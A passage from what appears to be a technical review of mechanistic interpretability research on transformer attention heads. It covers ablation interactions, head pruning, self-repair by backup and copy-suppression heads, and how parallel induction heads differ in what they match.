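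With patterns preserved, removing all eight heads does less harm than removing only the five. This can happen when one group does harm in the other's absence, and it explains the interaction of about −21 points, rather than a chain between the two groups. Singh and colleagues saw similar improvements when they tested second-layer heads individually, and suggest that the previous-token heads sometimes interfere with copying.

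To trace the connections between the layers, the researchers kept just one first-layer head and one second-layer head at a time, with values preserved. They counted a connection as active if the pair scored above 50%. First-layer Head 2 has active connections to second-layer Heads 1, 2 and 3, first-layer Head 5 to Heads 1 and 3, and first-layer Head 1 to Head 3. The best pair, first-layer Head 2 with second-layer Head 3, reaches 90%.

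This many-to-many wiring means that an induction head need not have a dedicated previous-token head. Most of the wiring stayed hidden when the researchers removed the first-layer heads one at a time. Only Head 2 seemed to matter much, because the network could still use the routes through the other two.

The researchers also tried to infer the connections between heads from the weights alone, using a score that compares the matrix one head writes with to the matrices a later head reads with. The score identified the strongest connections, but its results were much noisier overall than those from ablations.

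### A negative interaction in a particle-physics model

In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) draw the opposite conclusion from the sign of the interaction. They studied a small transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in high-energy collisions, by whether they come from a top quark. They removed six important heads, singly and in pairs, and measured how much the difference between the two classes' log-probabilities fell. Their "super-additivity" is the same quantity as $I(A,B)$, and they take a negative value as a sign of redundancy. They argue that when one head is missing, the other partly compensates because it carries a similar representation.

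By that argument, the value should be positive, because if a partner compensates for a missing head, removing either head alone does little harm, while removing both does much more. The most negative value in the study, −1.51, belongs to heads 1 and 2 in the first layer (L0H1 and L0H2). Their average outputs are very similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.92, but this doesn't change what the negative sign means.

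The published results give the damage from removing both heads together and the sum of the damages from removing each one alone, for all 15 pairs. Solving those sums for the six individual damages shows another problem with the pairs that share a layer.

| Pair | Stronger head removed | Weaker head removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1 and L0H2 | 1.51 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| L1H3 and L1H0 | 1.50 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
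| L1H3 and L1H1 | 1.50 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| L1H0 and L1H1 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In all four pairs, removing both heads does less harm than removing the stronger one alone. Neither redundant heads nor heads in series would behave this way. Interference could cause it, as in the first layer of the network that Singh and colleagues trained. But interference doesn't explain why, in every pair, removing both heads does the same damage as removing only the weaker one, to within 0.001.

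A simple programming error would explain the match. If ablating a second head in the same layer overwrote the first ablation instead of adding to it, only one head would be missing. None of the 11 pairs that span two layers shows this match. We can't tell from the published numbers whether this happened, but they are poor evidence that the same-layer heads are redundant.

The pairs that span layers are easier to interpret. L0H1 has interactions of −0.31 to −0.44 with the four later heads in the study. Rai and Ganguly again suggest that the rest of the circuit compensates for the loss of L0H1, but their tests of information flow show that it feeds all four. Parts in series should have negative interactions, so these results support the paper's account of a source head passing information to later ones.

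Other recent papers interpret the sign the same way. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy in language models, found that removing six heads together had a far smaller effect than the single removals would predict, with additivity ratios of 0.17 to 0.24. It concludes that the six heads compensate for each other almost entirely. But heads can't compensate for each other when all of them are missing, and a chain of dependent heads or a floor effect would fit the result better. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) interprets a negative value as redundancy between attention heads and MLP components in a medical language model, though it notes that its main example is a single, unreplicated measurement.

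### The pruning results of 2019

Before anyone had described induction heads, researchers already knew that many attention heads could be removed individually with little effect. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) studied an English-to-French translation model. They removed, one at a time, each of the 96 self-attention heads in its encoder, the half that reads the source sentence. Only eight removals made a statistically significant difference to translation quality, and four of those improved it.

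They also introduced the keep-one test that Singh and colleagues later adapted, which reduces one layer at a time to its best single head. Reducing any one layer of BERT caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Reducing most layers of the translation model also did little harm. The exception was the last layer connecting the two halves of the model, where keeping only one head lowered the translation score by 13.56 points from 36.05.

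Removing heads from across the whole network at once hurt performance much more. Michel and colleagues could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's with no noticeable loss, but performance dropped sharply beyond that. So although most heads could be removed individually with little effect, the models still needed the majority of them.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, went further. They removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads of an English-to-Russian model and lost only 0.15 points on the same translation score. They continued to train the encoder while removing heads, so the remaining heads could take over lost functions. Their result therefore shows how few heads a model can learn to manage with. Michel and colleagues did not retrain their models, so their result shows how many heads a model can lose without adapting.

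In a simplified attention model, *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) found that pruning could remove surplus heads until roughly one remained for each hidden feature in the data. Unlike an ordinary knock-out, the pruning procedure rescales the output of the remaining heads after each removal, which makes up for some of the lost signal.

### How far the small network is a guide

Singh and colleagues acknowledge their network's small scale as a limitation. Its residual stream has only 64 dimensions. Every training sequence also poses the same kind of problem, so all eight second-layer heads are free to perform induction. In a language model, a head with a high induction score may have other functions, and removing it can cause damage unrelated to induction.

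The small network's second layer is also its last, so self-repair among its induction heads is impossible. A large language model has many layers after its first induction heads. If removing one of those heads changes little, the cause could be passive redundancy or a response from a later component, and the small effect alone doesn't show which. Olsson and colleagues raised another possibility in 2022, that an MLP layer might rely on two attention heads and still work reasonably well with only one.

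The network's near-perfect accuracy also gives it a large margin to lose, which many models do not have. The intact Pythia 410M was right only 3.7% of the time on the random-token induction test. Xu found that removing just head 14 in layer 11 halved that accuracy, and removing the eight most selective heads reduced it to 0.1%. When a probability is as low as 3.7%, reducing the logit margin by just 0.7 roughly halves the probability, so removing one of the model's 11 induction heads can have a large effect even if the other ten are unchanged.

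## Do other heads take over when one is removed?

Other heads do take over in at least one well-studied case. When researchers remove the three heads that normally supply the answer to a simple name task, GPT-2 small performs almost as well, because later heads change their output. This is called self-repair. It differs from the additive contributions that Singh and colleagues found, where the remaining heads did not change. Most of the detailed evidence for self-repair comes from the name task, and nobody has clearly shown it among induction heads.

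### Direct and total effects

Distinguishing self-repair from plain addition takes two measurements. A head's *direct effect* is what its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through any later component. To compute it, researchers scale the head's output as the model's final normalisation step would, then take the dot product with the correct token's unembedding vector. The *total effect* is the change in the logit when researchers remove the head and let every later layer recompute.

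If nothing later responds to the removal, the logit falls by exactly the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the departure from that:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Here $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the removed head's direct effect. In the paper's example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has restored 0.3 of the lost 0.5. If heads only add their contributions, self-repair is zero, however many favour the same token.

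A positive value does not show which components compensated for the removal. To find them, researchers compare each component's direct effect before and after the removal. They can then *freeze* a suspected backup, holding it at its output from the intact model. If the backup's response was helping, freezing it makes the loss worse.

Pattern-preserving ablations cannot detect shifts in attention. Olsson and colleagues note that in an attention-only model, these ablations just subtract every term that contains the removed head. The definition above also suits only heads that contribute directly to the answer. An early head that works by influencing later heads may have almost no direct effect, and Rushing and Nanda list this focus on direct effects as a strong limitation of their work.

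### The name movers and their backups

In the name task described earlier, known as indirect object identification, GPT-2 small completes a sentence about Mary and John with "Mary". Wang and colleagues built such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name, which averaged 3.56. The model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time.

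The heads that detect the second "John" pass this information to a middle group of heads, which steers the name movers away from that name. The three name movers copy "Mary" to the output. They are 9.6 and 9.9 (heads 6 and 9 in layer 9) and 10.0 (head 0 in layer 10).

Wang and colleagues identified the name movers by *path patching*. They ran the model on a matching sentence with three unrelated names, took one head's output from that run, and inserted it into the original run only along the route from that head to the logits. They kept all other heads frozen, so the change in the score measured what the head contributed directly rather than through later heads.

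They then knocked out all three name movers at once, and the score fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching on the damaged model, other heads had become the main contributors. They labelled eight of these heads "backup name movers", using a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. In the intact model, four of the eight already looked much like name movers. Two attended equally to both names and copied both, and the last two attended mainly to "John".

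Gong and colleagues repeated the knockout with zero ablation and a single sentence template, and measured how much each of the 144 heads contributed directly to the margin between the two names.

| Contribution to the margin | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Whole model's margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |

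The heads' figures do not sum to the margin because MLP layers and the embedding also contribute. Without self-repair, the margin would have dropped to about 0.05. The backups supplied 1.11 of the recovery, only about half. The other 133 heads supplied the rest, as their net contribution to the margin changed from negative to positive. The backups already contributed 0.57 before the removal.

Freezing the eight backups at their original outputs reduced the damaged model's margin by a further 0.57, so their response does help to preserve the answer. This drop is smaller than the 1.11 they gained, perhaps because other components responded to the freezing in turn or because part of the gain came from normalisation.

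### Heads with less to suppress

Part of the recovery comes from the two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the logit of the name they attend to. After the knockout, Wang and colleagues found that both opposed the right answer less, and that 10.7 began to support it.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains why. In the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because it has just appeared. Head 10.7's query encodes that prediction, so the head attends back to the earlier "love", and its OV circuit lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues estimate that copy suppression explains 76.9% of what the head does on ordinary web text.

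On the name task, the name movers predict "Mary" and the negative heads partly suppress it. Removing the name movers weakens this prediction, so the negative heads attend to the name less and subtract less from its logit. The margin recovers somewhat, although no head has taken over the name movers' job. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair on this task to the two negative heads.

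The name movers' output reduces the backup heads' attention to the names, so removing the name movers makes the backups attend more to "Mary" and copy it more strongly. Most of the backups seem to respond to some part of the name movers' output other than the direction that predicts "Mary". McDougall and colleagues could not say what that part encodes.

### Layers that stop erasing, and the final rescaling

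In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation in a much larger model, Google DeepMind's 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They removed whole attention layers while the model recalled facts, and another attention layer made up for part of the loss. They also found that late MLP layers lower the logit of the model's top prediction.

Rushing and Nanda call this lowering "erasure" and show how it leads to self-repair. Suppose an early component adds $x$ to a logit, and a later component that depends on it subtracts $0.7x$. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. They traced the effect to individual MLP neurons. For one head in Llama-7B, the most helpful neuron alone restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. Which neuron helps depends on the text. In a smaller model,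 Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten most helpful for more than 16% of tokens.

Some self-repair needs no component to change at all. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. Heads that favour the same token tend to write in similar directions, so removing one usually shortens the stream. The model then divides by a smaller factor $S'$, which magnifies everything that remains. For a head in the last layer with nothing after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

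$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}} .$$

Suppose the ratio is 1.02, the correct token's logit is 10 and the head's direct effect is 0.5. The first term is +0.20 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5.

They estimate that rescaling restores about 30% of a head's direct effect. They counted only the 2% of tokens where the head mattered most, and limited each value to between 0% and 100% because the unrestricted averages were too extreme to use. They treat the figure as a rough indication. The paper also gives 30% as the share of *self-repair* that rescaling explains, which is a different quantity.

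Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair on ordinary training text, not just one task, and found it for many late-layer heads in several model families. The repair was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it more than made up for the lost effect, so removing the head improved the prediction. They concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain self-repair.

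### Does a backup switch on?

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) measures the mechanisms side by side and questions the idea of a backup that waits for a failure. It splits the repair on the name task into three parts that add up almost exactly to the total. When the team removed ten answer-copying heads from GPT-2 XL, the model restored 0.97 logits. Reduced copy suppression supplied 0.32 logits, and the net response of all the other heads and MLP layers supplied 0.51. That leaves about 0.14, or 14% of the repair, for normalisation.

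Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, 2026) argue that what looks like a backup switching on is a fixed response that was there all along. Removing a component compares only two states, so it cannot distinguish a switch from a gradual response. In each of four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carry about half of the model's verdict on whether a statement is true. To tell a switch from a gradual response, they moved these neurons in steps from their normal value to the value they take for the opposite statement, and measured how the contributions of later components changed.

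The contributions of 68 of the 81 later components changed roughly in a straight line as the neurons weakened, whereas a switch would stay flat up to some threshold and then jump. For 52 of them, the contribution moved in the opposite direction to the signal, so they opposed the verdict less, or supported it more, as the neurons weakened. On GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads that could respond fitted a line, and all seven moved in the opposite direction to the signal.

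Gong and colleagues' measurements support the gradual account, although they describe the backup name movers as dormant. When they reduced the name movers' output in four equal steps, the size of the backups' output rose almost linearly, by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0%. The backups' outputs still change after a knockout, so this is self-repair by Rushing and Nanda's definition, but no part of the model has to detect that something is missing. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that adjacent layers reduce the effect of the layers before them, which is also consistent with the gradual account.

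In Ahmad and colleagues' experiments, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response, much less than in the other studies. They moved a neuron's value towards its opposite instead of deleting a head, which does not necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream. The share that normalisation restores therefore depends partly on how researchers intervene.

### Larger models repair less of the loss

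Gupta and colleagues also compared six Pythia models on the name task. In each model, they removed heads with a combined direct effect of about 0.8 logits and measured how much of the margin the model lost. They repeated the removal with the backup heads frozen, then with both the backup and copy-suppression heads frozen. The table shows three of the models.

| Model | Direct effect removed | Loss, all heads free to respond | Loss, backups frozen | Loss, backups and suppressors frozen |
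|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

When the researchers removed heads, the smallest model made up the whole loss and ended slightly ahead of where it started, while the largest still lost about two thirds of what the removed heads had contributed. One reason is that copy-suppression heads normally take 1.1 logits off the margin in the small model, compared with 0.2 in the 12-billion-parameter model, so the small model can recover more when that suppression weakens.

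Backups still matter in the largest model, where freezing them added 0.30 to the loss. But the response is spread over 34 heads, compared with one in the 1-billion-parameter model, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that some of the changes may cancel out. The very large losses at 2.8 billion parameters show that freezing heads can itself have effects later in the model, so the differences between columns do not measure each group's share of the repair.

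The comparison covers one task and one trained model of each size, although a second model family, OPT, shows a similar trend. The comparison suggests that GPT-2 small, which made up for nearly all of its loss, is a poor guide to how well larger models compensate.

### Did models learn to have backups?

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads result from dropout, a training method that randomly sets some of a network's activations to zero so that the network learns not to rely on any one of them. Dropout cannot be the whole explanation, because McGrath and colleagues found compensation in models trained without it, and McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in Pythia models, also trained without it. The suppression was weaker in Pythia than in GPT-2, but the two model families differ in other ways too, so this doesn't show that dropout strengthens it.

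More likely, the responses are useful in the intact model and self-repair is a by-product. Copy suppression corrects overconfident predictions. McDougall and colleagues found that removing the direct effect of head 10.7 alone turned GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. The backup name movers also have a function in the intact model, since Rushing and Nanda saw them moving names in other kinds of text.

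Rushing and Nanda connect these observations through the *iterative inference* hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds a draft of the answer and each layer acts to reduce the remaining error. Several heads could then do the same job, and the first to do it would leave less error for the others to reduce. To support this, they gave the backups the same residual stream that the name movers read, and the backups began to move names. They call the hypothesis speculative and point out that some circuits do not seem to work this way.

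Self-repair could also be partly an artefact of the ablation, which can put a model into a state that no real text produces. Rushing and Nanda found that zero-ablating one last-layer head sometimes raised the correct logit, even though the head's direct effect on that logit was positive. Only normalisation came after that head, so the rescaling must have caused the rise. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factor fixed.

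Ahmad and colleagues also point out that setting a neuron to zero may not remove its signal. Suppose a neuron has a value of 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false counterpart. Setting it to 2 removes the information about which statement the model was given. Setting it to 0 puts it below its usual value for the false statement, which gives later layers a stronger false signal than either statement would. Mean ablation usually sets the value closer to the midpoint, but it can still be far off for individual pairs of statements.

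But the backup name movers respond to more than general disruption. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much removing them disturbed the output. The known backups stood out clearly from other heads when the researchers removed the real name movers, but not when they removed the matched sets. Most of the backups' response also remained when they held normalisation fixed.

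### What about induction heads?

Rushing and Nanda report that induction heads "don't seem to be self-repaired", but they describe this as anecdotal and give no measurements. They suggest that a model may always need these heads, so each one does its job on every text. Such heads would have little spare capacity to compensate when another is removed.

Gong and colleagues come closest to a direct test. In GPT-2 small, they removed a set of induction heads, then froze each remaining head in turn to see how much its response had been helping. The heads whose importance grew most after the removal tended to help most, but only weakly (rank correlation 0.19). The correlation does not show how much of the loss the heads made up for. The test also covered all the remaining heads, so the ones that helped may not have been induction heads.

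They also removed the four strongest induction heads from eight other models, together with ten more heads that their method had selected. This did more damage than removing the four with ten random heads. But the damage was similar when the extra ten were each model's next-strongest induction heads, as we would expect if the contributions of induction heads add up and removing one head doesn't change what the others contribute.

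The same ambiguity affects *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, where removing a model's five strongest induction heads eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit it got from repeated text. The remaining benefit could come from heads that changed their behavior after the removal or from heads that kept working as before.

Heads in the same layer cannot respond to each other, so the five induction heads in layer 12 of the 24-layer model from *Through the Bottleneck* cannot back each other up. Induction heads in later layers could respond to the loss of earlier ones.

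Copy suppression gives a reason to expect that heads other than induction heads make up for some of the loss when an induction head is removed. McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 in GPT-2 small is also the model's strongest *anti-induction* head, meaning that on repeated random tokens it lowers the logit of the token that induction predicts. If it does this in response to the induction heads' prediction, removing one of those heads should weaken the suppression. That would offset part of the loss even if no other induction head did more than before.

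To show that induction heads back each other up, researchers would have to measure the direct effects of later induction heads before and after removing an earlier one, with normalisation held fixed. Freezing any heads whose effects changed would then show whether those changes had preserved the prediction.

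## Do parallel induction heads all do the same thing?

Induction heads that look alike on a repeated sequence can behave differently on other text. Some respond only to longer matches, and others match words by rhyme or meaning. These differences explain part of the apparent redundancy, but the heads still overlap on simple repeats. Researchers have compared only a few of them closely.

### Long and short matches in GPT-2 small

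In the most detailed comparison, Kissane and colleagues studied heads 1 and 5 of layer 5 in GPT-2 small (written 5.1 and 5.5) using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to represent a layer's activity as a sum of a few recurring patterns, called features.

Each of the layer's 12 heads collects 64 numbers from the positions it attends to, and a further matrix then writes them to the residual stream. Placed end to end, the 12 sets form a vector $z$ of 768 numbers. The autoencoder approximates this vector as

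$$z \approx b + \sum_i f_i(z)\, d_i .$$

Here $d_i$ is the unit direction of feature $i$, $f_i(z)$ is the feature's strength at that position, and $b$ is a constant. Most strengths are zero at any given position, and in layer 5 only about 20 features are active on average. Many features are easy to describe. For example, one feature in another small model is active when the current token appeared just before "board" earlier in the text.

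To find out which heads produce a feature, Kissane and colleagues cut its direction into 12 blocks, one per head, and compared their lengths. The share of head $k$ in feature $i$ is

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j} \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert} .$$

Suppose one head's block has length 0.98 and the other 11 each have length 0.06. That head's share is 0.98 / 1.64, or about 60%. The share is a quick way to choose which features to look at, but it depends only on the autoencoder's weights, so it doesn't measure how much the head contributes on a particular text.

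The researchers then looked at the ten features in which each head had the largest share. For 5.1, they saw features that respond when at least two tokens match the earlier passage, as when "A B C … A B" leads to C. The features for 5.5 mostly needed only one matching token. Ten features per head, judged by eye, are weak evidence, so the researchers tested the idea in two ways that do not involve the autoencoder.

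They first built sequences of random tokens with matches of varying length, and measured how much each head attended to the token that induction points to. With one matching token, 5.1 scored below 0.3 and 5.5 about 0.7. With two or more, 5.1 rose above 0.7, while 5.5 rose much less sharply. The direct effect of 5.1 on the correct token's logit also jumped at two matching tokens, while that of 5.5 stayed roughly constant.

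For the other test, they collected longer matches from real training text and replaced the earlier matching token, the A in "A B", with a random one. B still matched, so a head that needs only one matching token could keep working. Head 5.1's average score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43.

The usual test for induction heads almost completely hides this difference. When a sequence of 50 random tokens repeats once, the prefix-matching score averages over 49 positions in the second copy. Only one token matches at the first of these positions, but at least two match at the other 48. A head that ignored one-token matches would therefore lose only about 2% of its score.

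### How strict a match must be

Two heads can follow the same matching rule and still behave as differently as 5.1 and 5.5. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, describe a two-layer circuit that shows how. In the first layer, $k$ heads copy the preceding $k$ tokens forward, each from a fixed distance. A single induction head in the second layer then compares the latest $k$ tokens with the $k$ tokens before each candidate position. It gives each candidate a weight proportional to

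$$\exp\Big(\sum_{r=1}^{k} \beta_r\, m_r\Big),$$

where $m_r$ is 1 if the $r$-th most recent token matches and 0 if it does not, and $\beta_r$ sets how much that match counts. The researchers trained small transformers on random sequences in which the next token depended on the previous two. The trained induction heads attended to full and partial matches much as the formula predicts.

Suppose one candidate competes with 200 positions with no matching tokens, and every matching token counts equally. The formula then gives the candidate these shares of the head's attention.

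| Value of β | One token matches | Two tokens match |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.999 |

The two heads differ in only one number, yet the one with the lower value behaves much like 5.1 and the other much like 5.5. The results from GPT-2 small are therefore consistent with 5.1 and 5.5 differing only in degree, but they do not rule out a difference in wiring, since 5.1 might read from earlier heads that 5.5 does not.

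The same circuit can handle longer matches with only one induction head, provided it has one first-layer head for each token in the match. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) trained attention-only models on sequences where the best prediction depends on the previous two tokens. Models with three heads per layer learned this, but models with one head per layer did no better than predicting from a single token. We would expect this if the bottleneck is in the earlier layer, although the experiment changed the number of heads in both layers at once.

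### Two pairs of heads in small models

Kissane and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier one, in which both induction heads of a two-layer model used longer matches. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, 2023) studied heads 1.5 and 1.6 of an attention-only model trained on web text. They proposed sets of routes through the network that might explain what the two heads do. To test each set, they fed the real text into its routes and unrelated text into all other routes through the heads, then measured how much the prediction error changed on each token.

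On their scale, 100% means the error never changed, and 0% means the proposal was no better than assuming the two heads do nothing. The standard account, in which one previous-token head feeds the induction heads, scored 28.2%. Letting the other first-layer heads pass on information about the relevant tokens raised this to 48.6%. Letting the heads compare three recent tokens instead of one raised it to 55.2%.

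This is weaker evidence against specialisation than it first appears, because Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the two heads together, and most of the improvement from longer matches could have come from one of them. They also found that the heads differ, in that head 1.5 copies some tokens because such tokens tend to recur, whatever came before them. Adding the routes needed for this "parroting" raised the score to 73.5%.

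*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) compares another pair of induction heads, in a two-layer model. It measures roughly how much small changes to a head's weights would harm the model's predictions. The two heads scored nearly the same on the training data as a whole, but one scored clearly higher on computer code. When the researchers removed that head, the predictions that worsened most tended to involve punctuation and special characters. When they removed the other, the worst-affected predictions more often involved ordinary language. Both heads perform induction, so the researchers describe the first as only partly specialised in code.

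### Choosing between earlier occurrences

If a token has occurred several times, an induction head could attend to several places. The four Qwen2.5-1.5B heads mentioned earlier favor different occurrences, such as the latest or the first. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) took these four from five heads in layer 15 with similar attention patterns, and showed the model a phrase from *Richard III* seven times.

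Most of these choices make little difference to the output on that text, because every repetition continues the same way. A head that attends to the first occurrence copies the same token as one that attends to the latest. The choice of occurrence matters when the continuations differ, such as when a variable in a program changes its value.

Saanum and Schulz also scrambled the third repetition, so that its word order no longer predicted the later repetitions. Two of the heads almost stopped attending to it. In another test, they made three scrambled versions of the phrase and showed the model each version three times, in a mixed order. Most of the heads attended more to earlier copies of the same version, even though all three versions contained the same tokens.

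Matching longer runs of tokens could explain much of this. A token in a scrambled copy usually has different neighbours, so a head that compares several preceding tokens finds only a partial match there. Saanum and Schulz suggest instead that the heads adapt over the course of the sequence, because one head spread its attention evenly at first and only later attended more to the matching version. But near the start of the sequence there is often no earlier copy of the same version to attend to, so some of this change would appear even if the head's rule stayed fixed. The abstract reports these patterns for one phrase and its scrambled versions, so it is unclear how general they are.

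Some heads in Llama-2-7b are also sensitive to context, as in Qwen. Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald (2026), in *France or Spain or Germany or France*, examined the nine heads that mattered most for repeating sentences. In one example, the first sentence places a philosophy course in "France or Spain" and a mathematics course in "Germany or France". The second sentence repeats the list of countries and stops just before the last one. At that point, the heads attended strongly to the later "France" in the first sentence, which followed "Germany or". They attended to it much less when the first sentence had the last two countries in the opposite order. This again fits a preference for matching several recent tokens.

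### Matching by sound or meaning

In most of these examples, the heads match the current token with an earlier copy of it. The rhyming head that Luger and colleagues found in Claude Haiku 3.5 also matches tokens that sound similar, so it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Other heads in the model match words across languages, opposites, or family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". Some match the first item of one list with the first item of another.

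To see how the rhyming head works, Luger and colleagues split its attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each end of the connection. In a literal induction head, the main pair would be "the current token is X" and "the previous token was X". In the rhyming head, it was an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a line break after an "ee" sound. The head attended to a line break and promoted a line break, which is ordinary copying, so it differed from a literal induction head only in its QK circuit.

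The rhyming head also handles exact repeats. In the same poem, it attends from the second "I'm" to the token that followed the first one. This makes sense because a repeated word sounds the same. A head that matches loosely can therefore replace an exact-match head on repeated text, although an exact-match head cannot replace it on a rhyme.

In *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) use "induction" more broadly. In their example, a head attends to "pen" and raises the logit of "writing", because the pen's purpose was given earlier in the text. They looked for such heads among the 384 in InternLM2-1.8B. They selected cases where a head attended to one term at least 2.2 times as strongly as to any other token, and measured how much it favoured the related term over the other words in the text. For each of seven relations, such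 as "part of" and "used for", 5 to 15 heads stood out.

These heads don't necessarily search for an earlier occurrence of the current token, and they promote a different token from the one they attend to. They are not induction heads by the definition used here, so they do little to explain why models have several induction heads. But they raise the similar question of why each relation has several heads of its own.

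### Copying tokens and copying words

The best causal evidence for specialisation comes from heads that copy whole words. A word such as "waxwing" may take three tokens, "w", "ax" and "wing". A model can copy the tokens one at a time or copy the whole word as a unit. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that do either in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

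Their test uses a sequence of random tokens followed by a multi-token word, then the same random tokens again. The researchers recorded a head's output just before the word would reappear, and inserted it into another run of the model where the first half of the text contained different tokens. If this made the word's *second* token more likely, the head must have carried information about more than the next token. They called these *concept* heads. To find *token* heads, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the effect on the very next token.

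Few heads ranked near the top on both scores, and the two scores did not correlate. The two kinds of head also tended to attend to different tokens. When the next word was "windowpane", token heads attended to its first token, "window", and concept heads to its last, "ane".

Feucht and colleagues then gave the models lists of words to copy or transform, and replaced the outputs of one group of heads with their averages. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7b.

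| Task | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Copy English words | Little change | Little change |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | Little change | Large drop |

Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly, though the effect of removing token heads was less clear in Pythia 6.9B. When the researchers removed 32 token heads from Llama-2-7b, the model paraphrased a sentence it was asked to copy. With the same number removed, Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as a shorter, equivalent expression.

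The results for English words look like redundancy between two different kinds of head. Either group alone seems able to copy a familiar word, although neither can do everything the other does. Removing both groups together would test this directly. If they work in parallel, the model should then fail to copy English words, and the damage should be much larger than the sum of the effects of removing each group alone.

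The two groups also carry different information. Feucht and colleagues inserted the outputs of the 80 strongest concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian translation into a Japanese-to-Chinese one. The model then tended to produce the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. A follow-up paper, *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025), used the heads' weights to extract parts of Llama-2-7b's internal vectors. In the part that concept heads read, sums such as "Athens − Greece + China" gave the right word 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the full vectors. The part that token heads read worked for word forms, as in "coding − code + dance", which gives "dancing".

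### How much of the redundancy does specialisation explain?

Close comparisons cover only a few heads: one pair in GPT-2 small, two pairs in the two-layer models, and a group of five in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In Llama-3-8B, *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that about 3% of heads, or around 30, have a prefix-matching score of at least 0.3. GPT-2 small also has several candidates besides 5.1 and 5.5. The analysis of the Mary and John sentences listed four induction heads, and 5.1 was not among them. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) found that only two of those four are in the top ten by its own score.

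Published examples may also overstate how often parallel induction heads differ. Luger and colleagues recommend looking for heads at the extremes of a measure, because these are often the easiest to interpret. This method works well for finding a rhyming head, but it is a poor way to estimate how many induction heads are nearly identical. A fair estimate would need a random sample of pairs, tested on the same range of texts.

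Many of the differences are probably a matter of degree. Match length can vary smoothly, as the formula from D'Angelo and colleagues shows, and a head can specialise partly in code. Token and concept heads are closer to separate kinds, since removing each group hurts performance on different tasks. But some heads do both. Head 11.2 in Llama-2-7b has the third-highest token-copying score, yet it also attends to the ends of words. In OLMo-2-7B, some of the strongest concept heads copied single tokens earlier in training.

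Induction heads also overlap with other types of head, so a newly named kind of induction head is not always a new set of heads. Function-vector heads tend to have high induction scores, and *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* found that the strongest induction heads also tend to have high function-vector scores. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", which continue abstract patterns instead of particular tokens. Because their scores correlate strongly with function-vector scores (0.82), the paper treats the two as essentially the same heads.

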